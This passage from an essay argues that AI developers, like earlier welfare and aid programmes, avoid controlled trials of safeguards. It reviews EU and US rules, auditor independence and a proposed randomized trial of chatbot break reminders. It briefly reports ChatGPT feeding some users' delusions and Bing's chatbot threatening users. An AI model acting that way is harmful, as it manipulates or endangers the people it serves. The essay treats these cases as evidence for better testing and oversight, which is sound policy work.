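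Kenya tried hiring extra teachers on short contracts, which had worked well in earlier trials. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013) reports that test scores rose where a charity ran the scheme but not where the government did. The teachers and contracts were meant to be the same, so the difference apparently came from who ran the scheme.

The researchers found this by randomly assigning schools to the charity or the government, which suggests that the best answer to Pritchett is more trials in more places. The welfare trials support this view. Each state ran its own version with its ordinary staff, in places with strong and weak job markets, and Gueron reports that the average results were fairly consistent. She concedes that other fields have had less consistent results and that nobody knows quite why welfare was different. Unlike a single trial, a few trials under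 ordinary conditions can at least show whether an effect varies a lot.

### Undoing it

In 2019, Andrés Manuel López Obrador's new government abruptly ended PROGRESA, by then called Prospera, which was supporting about a quarter of Mexican households. The government moved the money to a new school grant that was much less focused on the poor and closely resembled a Mexico City scheme that had done little for schooling.

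Good evidence had helped PROGRESA survive under one new president, but it didn't stop a later one from ending the programme, by then called Prospera. In *Rolling Back Progresa*, Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl (2025) compared places where many families had received Prospera with places where few had. They estimate that ending it cut school enrolment among boys of high-school age by 12 percentage points in places where every household had received it, compared with places where none had. This wasn't a randomized trial, but the two groups of places had followed similar trends before the programme ended. They also point out that the original trial was old by then, and that a long-running programme gives researchers few chances to update the evidence.

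In 2025 the American government cut back its testing. In February the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, cancelled 89 contracts worth about $900 million at the Institute of Education Sciences, which had funded many of the country's trials in schools. In March the institute lost roughly 90 percent of its staff. One of the cancelled studies was a randomized trial of extra support for students with disabilities who were preparing to leave high school. The cancellation ended the students' support partway through the trial, before researchers could find out whether it worked.

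The US Agency for International Development (USAID) fared even worse. The new administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025, cancelled more than 80 percent of the agency's programmes by March, and moved what was left to the State Department in July. USAID had paid for many trials in poor countries, and had a fund that gave new ideas more money as the evidence for them improved. Its chief economist, Dean Karlan, resigned in February. He had spent his career running randomized trials and had been trying to steer the agency's spending towards programmes with good evidence.

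The government made these cuts because it wanted to spend less and, at USAID, because it objected to much of what the agency did, not because it had discovered that trials didn't work. Trials were easy to cut because they depended on the same budgets and political goodwill as the programmes they tested. The rule that drug companies must run trials is much harder to undo this way, because the companies pay for the trials themselves.

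## What this predicts for AI, and what could bring testing about

AI developers pay for their own safety tests, so a government can't end those tests by cutting a budget, but a developer can decide on its own not to run them. If nothing changes, the reasons people avoided trials in other fields should also affect which tests AI developers run and publish over the next few years.

### Predictions that could turn out wrong

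The predictions below concern controlled experiments on safety interventions that leading developers publish by the end of 2028.

| Prediction | What would count against it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will test changes to models more than product features, and reviews and other procedures least | As many published experiments on procedures as on training methods | Supported |
| Most tests will use surrogate outcomes | Most tests of features for ordinary users measure sleep, distress or another real outcome | Supported |
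| Developers will rarely report that a safeguard they still use has failed | Several such reports from different companies | Mostly supported |
| Developers will test least the safeguards their reputation depends on | The safeguards a company advertises most get as many tests as its others | A few cases point the other way |
| Testing will increase after a loss of trust or a new legal requirement | No increase in the two years after a scandal or a new law | Partly supported |
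| Laws that require disclosure but not testing will lead to few extra experiments | Developers covered by such a law start publishing many more comparisons with and without safeguards | Too early to tell |

The two predictions with the most support, that developers will rarely study procedures or real outcomes, reveal the least about whether developers are avoiding bad news. Both are hard to study, so developers would probably neglect them anyway. Features that are easy to test provide better evidence. An auditor could take the easily tested features a company launched in a year and compare the share of safety features it A/B tested with the share of other features it A/B tested. If difficulty were the only obstacle to testing, the two shares should be similar.

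Counting published failures would also help. If a third of safeguards don't work, about ten of every 30 published tests should report a failure. There would be only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of two or fewer, so a count that low would mean either that developers were unusually good at choosing safeguards or that some results were missing.

Only tests of whether a safeguard reduces harm should count, because in other tests finding no effect can be good news. For example, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers with and without "safety summaries", part of its work on recognizing risks that emerge gradually, and found no meaningful difference in which answers users preferred. This comparison was controlled, but it tested whether the safeguard made ordinary chats worse.

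One fairly good example supports the prediction about lost trust. By October 2025, OpenAI faced a lawsuit from the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide, as well as reports that ChatGPT had fed some users' delusions. That month it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which contained far more measurement than it had released on the subject before. OpenAI estimated that its updated model gave 65 to 80 percent fewer answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about severe mental illness, suicide or emotional reliance on AI.

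The estimates from real conversations are before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI also made a fairer comparison by testing the new and previous models on the same set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. An automated grader approved 92 percent of the new model's answers and 27 percent of the previous model's. But OpenAI had selected conversations that were likely to produce bad answers. If staff chose them because the previous model had handled them badly, that model was bound to score poorly, and some of the improvement would be regression to the mean.

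OpenAI therefore measured more after losing trust, and it chose the tests itself, as the example of the prosecutor and the judge predicts for a developer that people doubt. But it didn't report a trial showing whether users were better off. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* expressed hope that OpenAI would later release figures showing whether the harms had become less common. These would be useful, but without a control group they couldn't show that OpenAI's changes caused any decline.

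### What the new rules require

No AI rule goes as far as the American drug law of 1962, which kept untested new drugs off the market, but the European Union's rules come closest.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The second draft of the Code required developers to compare a model's risk "with and without" safeguards, which *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* supported. The final version, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, still requires a comparison, but now between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk with the model "fully elicited", meaning that testers have done everything they can to bring out its abilities.

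The new wording makes it easier to change both the safeguards and the testers' effort between tests. Suppose experts trying hard can get an unprotected model to complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks. With the same effort, they can get the protected version to complete 40, while testers making an ordinary effort get it to complete only 5. Comparing 60 with 5 suggests that the safeguards block 55 tasks, but with equal effort they block only 20. The Code discourages this comparison by requiring developers to test their safeguards against determined attackers, and to test most thoroughly the ones that the release decision depends on.

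The Code also addresses the problem that outsiders can usually test only the protected version of a model. Developers must give some independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

The Code is much weaker on harm to ordinary users. It names four risks that every developer must assess:

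- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Loss of control over a model.
- Large-scale cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people.

Developers must also consider other dangers, including to public mental health, but have more freedom to decide that these don't qualify. A company could easily follow the Code without testing its break reminders. The full results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones.

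American rules mostly require developers to describe what they do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must explain how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" and uses third parties to assess whether they work. The section doesn't specify a test or how good the evidence must be. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could comply by announcing that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but its reading fits the section's text.

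California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban should discourage exaggeration, but the exception may discourage testing, because a company can sincerely say that a safeguard works until the safeguard fails a test. Courts could remove this incentive to avoid testing by ruling that it is unreasonable to praise a safeguard without running a cheap and obvious test.

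| Rule | Status | What it requires on safeguards | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Test whether they work, including under attack | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Describe how the developer applies and reviews them | The developer describes its own approach |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Describe "in detail" how the developer applies them | Lawmakers dropped an audit requirement |
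| White House Accord | Voluntary | Set up internal controls and board oversight | External auditors |

Both states considered going further. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the audits would have checked only whether developers followed their own protocols. The requirement in New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* is close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits third-party audits but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A separate New York State Senate bill would have a state office set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028. That office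 could require controlled tests, which would make the bill more useful than the act for bringing testing about.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight that the government may make binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to set standards for their controls in January, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. If those standards cover only whether a company has and follows a review process, an auditor could approve a process that prevents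 no harm. The January standards are therefore a good opportunity to require evidence that at least some controls work.

### Who chooses the auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it matters who hires the auditors. Polluting factories there had to pay for regular environmental audits, and each chose its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported in 2013 on a two-year trial with 473 factories. For a random half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

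Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for dust and soot in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because a false report was now harder to get. The researchers introduced random assignment, the pay changes and the repeat checks together, so the trial can't fully separate their effects.

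If AI companies choose and pay their own auditors under the Accord, they will be using Gujarat's old system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and want to prevent companies from shopping for favourable ones. They also recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body could collect the fees and assign each company a qualified auditor at random, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

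The repeat checks carry over to AI only in part. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney. A second team could likewise repeat a test on a saved copy of a model, but it couldn't measure whether a release review is good enough in the same way. Qualified auditors are also scarce, so a lottery might sometimes have only one or two to choose from.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon, where auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

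An auditor who confirms that a company runs its filter as promised hasn't shown that the filter reduces harm. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They want audits to cover self-harm and addiction to AI, which developers following the EU Code can more easily leave out. An auditor with those powers could ask for a controlled test of a safeguard, or at least report that the company has never run one.

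### Buyers, insurers and shared trials

A large buyer of AI could make a trial a condition of payment, as Medicare did for lung surgery. For example, a school district could buy a chatbot on condition that its schools start using a new safety feature in random order and a university measures the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require auditing when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. This approach suits features sold to institutions quite well, but not those for ordinary chatbot users, who are each too small a customer to demand a trial.

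Insurers could charge developers less for using safeguards backed by good evidence. Suppose a developer expects $10 million a year in claims from harmed users, and a trial shows that a safeguard prevents 20 percent of them. An insurer could take up to $2 million off the premium and be no worse off. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and there are none for catastrophes that have never happened. Insurers may also prefer to stop covering AI. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require AI companies that sell to the government to have explicit cover.

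Several developers could also run one trial together. Four companies with 250,000 users in each group would have a million per group, and they could publish the combined result without naming which company's version did worst. This would reduce the risk to each company's reputation, which Pritchett's model suggests is a major obstacle to testing. But a good average could hide one company's useless product, so each company should get its own result privately and a regulator should see them all. The companies would also have to agree on definitions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that policymakers can't combine studies that use different outcomes and methods.

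A public register of trials would make missing results visible, as it did for drugs. But AI companies can announce results on their own websites, so a regulator, an auditor or a large buyer, rather than journals, would have to require registration.

Shortages may create other opportunities for trials, as a shortage of streptomycin did. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company was exploring how to connect users directly with mental-health professionals. No company could offer this at once to everyone who seems too attached to a chatbot. A lottery would be a fair way to allocate the first places among people who aren't in immediate danger, and it would also show whether the service helps.

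### A trial of break reminders

Break reminders are a good safeguard to test first because they cost little and delaying them briefly does little harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A separate estimate put the share of users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent at 0.15 percent too. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Platformer, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people.

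Reminders seem more likely to affect attachment than suicidal intent, so attachment is the better main outcome. OpenAI already uses reminders, so this trial would suit a competitor with a similar product. OpenAI could instead compare a new kind of reminder with its current one.

An account enters the trial when its user first spends an hour in continuous conversation. The trial then randomly assigns the account to start receiving reminders either immediately or eight weeks later. Nobody sees a reminder before entering, so reminders can't influence who enters. Both groups keep crisis help and every other safeguard.

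The main outcome is the share of accounts with at least one conversation in the eighth week that shows signs of attachment. The same automated detector checks both groups, without information about which group an account is in. Accounts that become inactive stay in the count, because reminders may cause some people to leave.

The sample-size formula gives about 992,000 accounts per group to detect a 10 percent fall in the share of accounts flagged for signs of attachment, starting from 0.15 percent. The researchers would then expect about 1,488 flagged accounts without reminders and 1,339 with them. If a fifth of users have stopped using the chatbot by the eighth week, each group needs about 1.24 million accounts. The trial could be much smaller if heavy users show signs of attachment more often than average, as seems likely. If 1 percent of them do, 148,000 accounts per group would be enough,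 before allowing for people who leave.

These figures are based on a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends 0.5 percent for new claims about cause and effect, which would require about 70 percent more people.

**Stopping rule.** A board from outside the company checks the results when a quarter, half and three-quarters of the accounts have finished. It stops the trial for success only if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in 1,000. The late group then gets reminders immediately. The board can stop the trial on weaker evidence if signs of suicidal intent are more common with reminders, because an interruption might hurt someone in distress.

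**Registration.** Before enrolling the first account, the company publishes the design, the model version, the planned analysis and a date for releasing the results. It also says how it will act on the results. For example, it might keep the reminders if the estimated fall is at least 10 percent and redesign them if the trial rules out a fall of 5 percent or more.

Conversations stay with the company, because they are private and often painful. An independent statistician keeps the list of who is in which group. The company sends the statistician only a code for each account and whether the detector flagged it. The statistician does the main analysis and can publish it without the company's permission. An auditor checks a sample of the company's records to confirm that it sent the right data.

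The detector analyzes only what people type, so it can't measure whether someone slept better, called a friend, or switched to a competitor's chatbot. Reminders could reduce the number of flagged conversations just by making people chat less. The company should therefore also survey a random sample from each group about sleep, loneliness and time with other people. With 5,000 replies per group, the survey could detect a very small difference, about 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers would need to check that people in the two groups were equally likely to reply.

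The detector also makes mistakes. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Suppose half of the flagged users aren't attached to the chatbot, and reminders don't change how often those users are flagged. A real fall of 10 percent would then look like a fall of 5 percent, and detecting it would take about 4.1 million accounts per group. Clinicians could review a random sample of flagged conversations to show how serious this problem is.

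### When demands for proof delay protection

People who ask for better evidence can end up helping those who want nothing done. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for "evidence-based" AI rules with the tobacco industry's long campaign against regulation. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

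Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence until they happen. A regulator that waits for proof will therefore tend to neglect the dangers that are hardest to study, and companies will have little reason to study them.

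This is a serious objection to requiring a trial before anyone can introduce a safeguard, but a much weaker one to testing a safeguard while introducing it. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 100 cases of harm a month if everyone had it. A company that spends a year collecting proof before launching it allows 1,200 cases that it could have prevented. If the company instead gives it to half of its users now and the rest two months later, it allows 100, and it also finds out whether the safeguard works. If the safeguard is useless, the delay has done no harm, and the company can start looking for a better one ten months sooner.

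Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish between rules that limit what developers may do and rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a nutrition label is the second. They accept that uncertainty can justify postponing bans, but they think it is a reason to adopt rules about documentation, outside assessment and incident reporting immediately, because these produce the missing evidence. Controlled experiments on safeguards aren't among their 15 proposals, but a duty to run them would fit the same argument. Casper and colleagues also describe a legal problem, in which lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down. The duty would help with this if every developer had to keep test results, because careful developers would no longer be the only ones with damaging files.

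The burden of proof should also depend on what a developer wants to do. A developer that adds a cheap, low-risk safeguard needs only a plausible reason and a plan to test it. A developer that wants to release a dangerous model on the grounds that its safeguards will contain the danger should have to show beforehand that they work. For weapons filters, this means laboratory tests. The 1962 drug law similarly required proof from the companies selling the product, whereas tobacco companies demanded it from the people who wanted to protect smokers.

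Even with testing while acting, a company that dislikes an expensive safeguard could run a small trial, find no clear effect and use that as an excuse to remove it. In a trial with 10,000 users per group, the control group would be expected to have only about 15 flagged accounts, so the trial would almost certainly miss a 10 percent improvement. Regulators should therefore not let a company drop a required safeguard after an inconclusive trial. The company should have to show that the trial was large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit and that it registered the trial before seeing any results.
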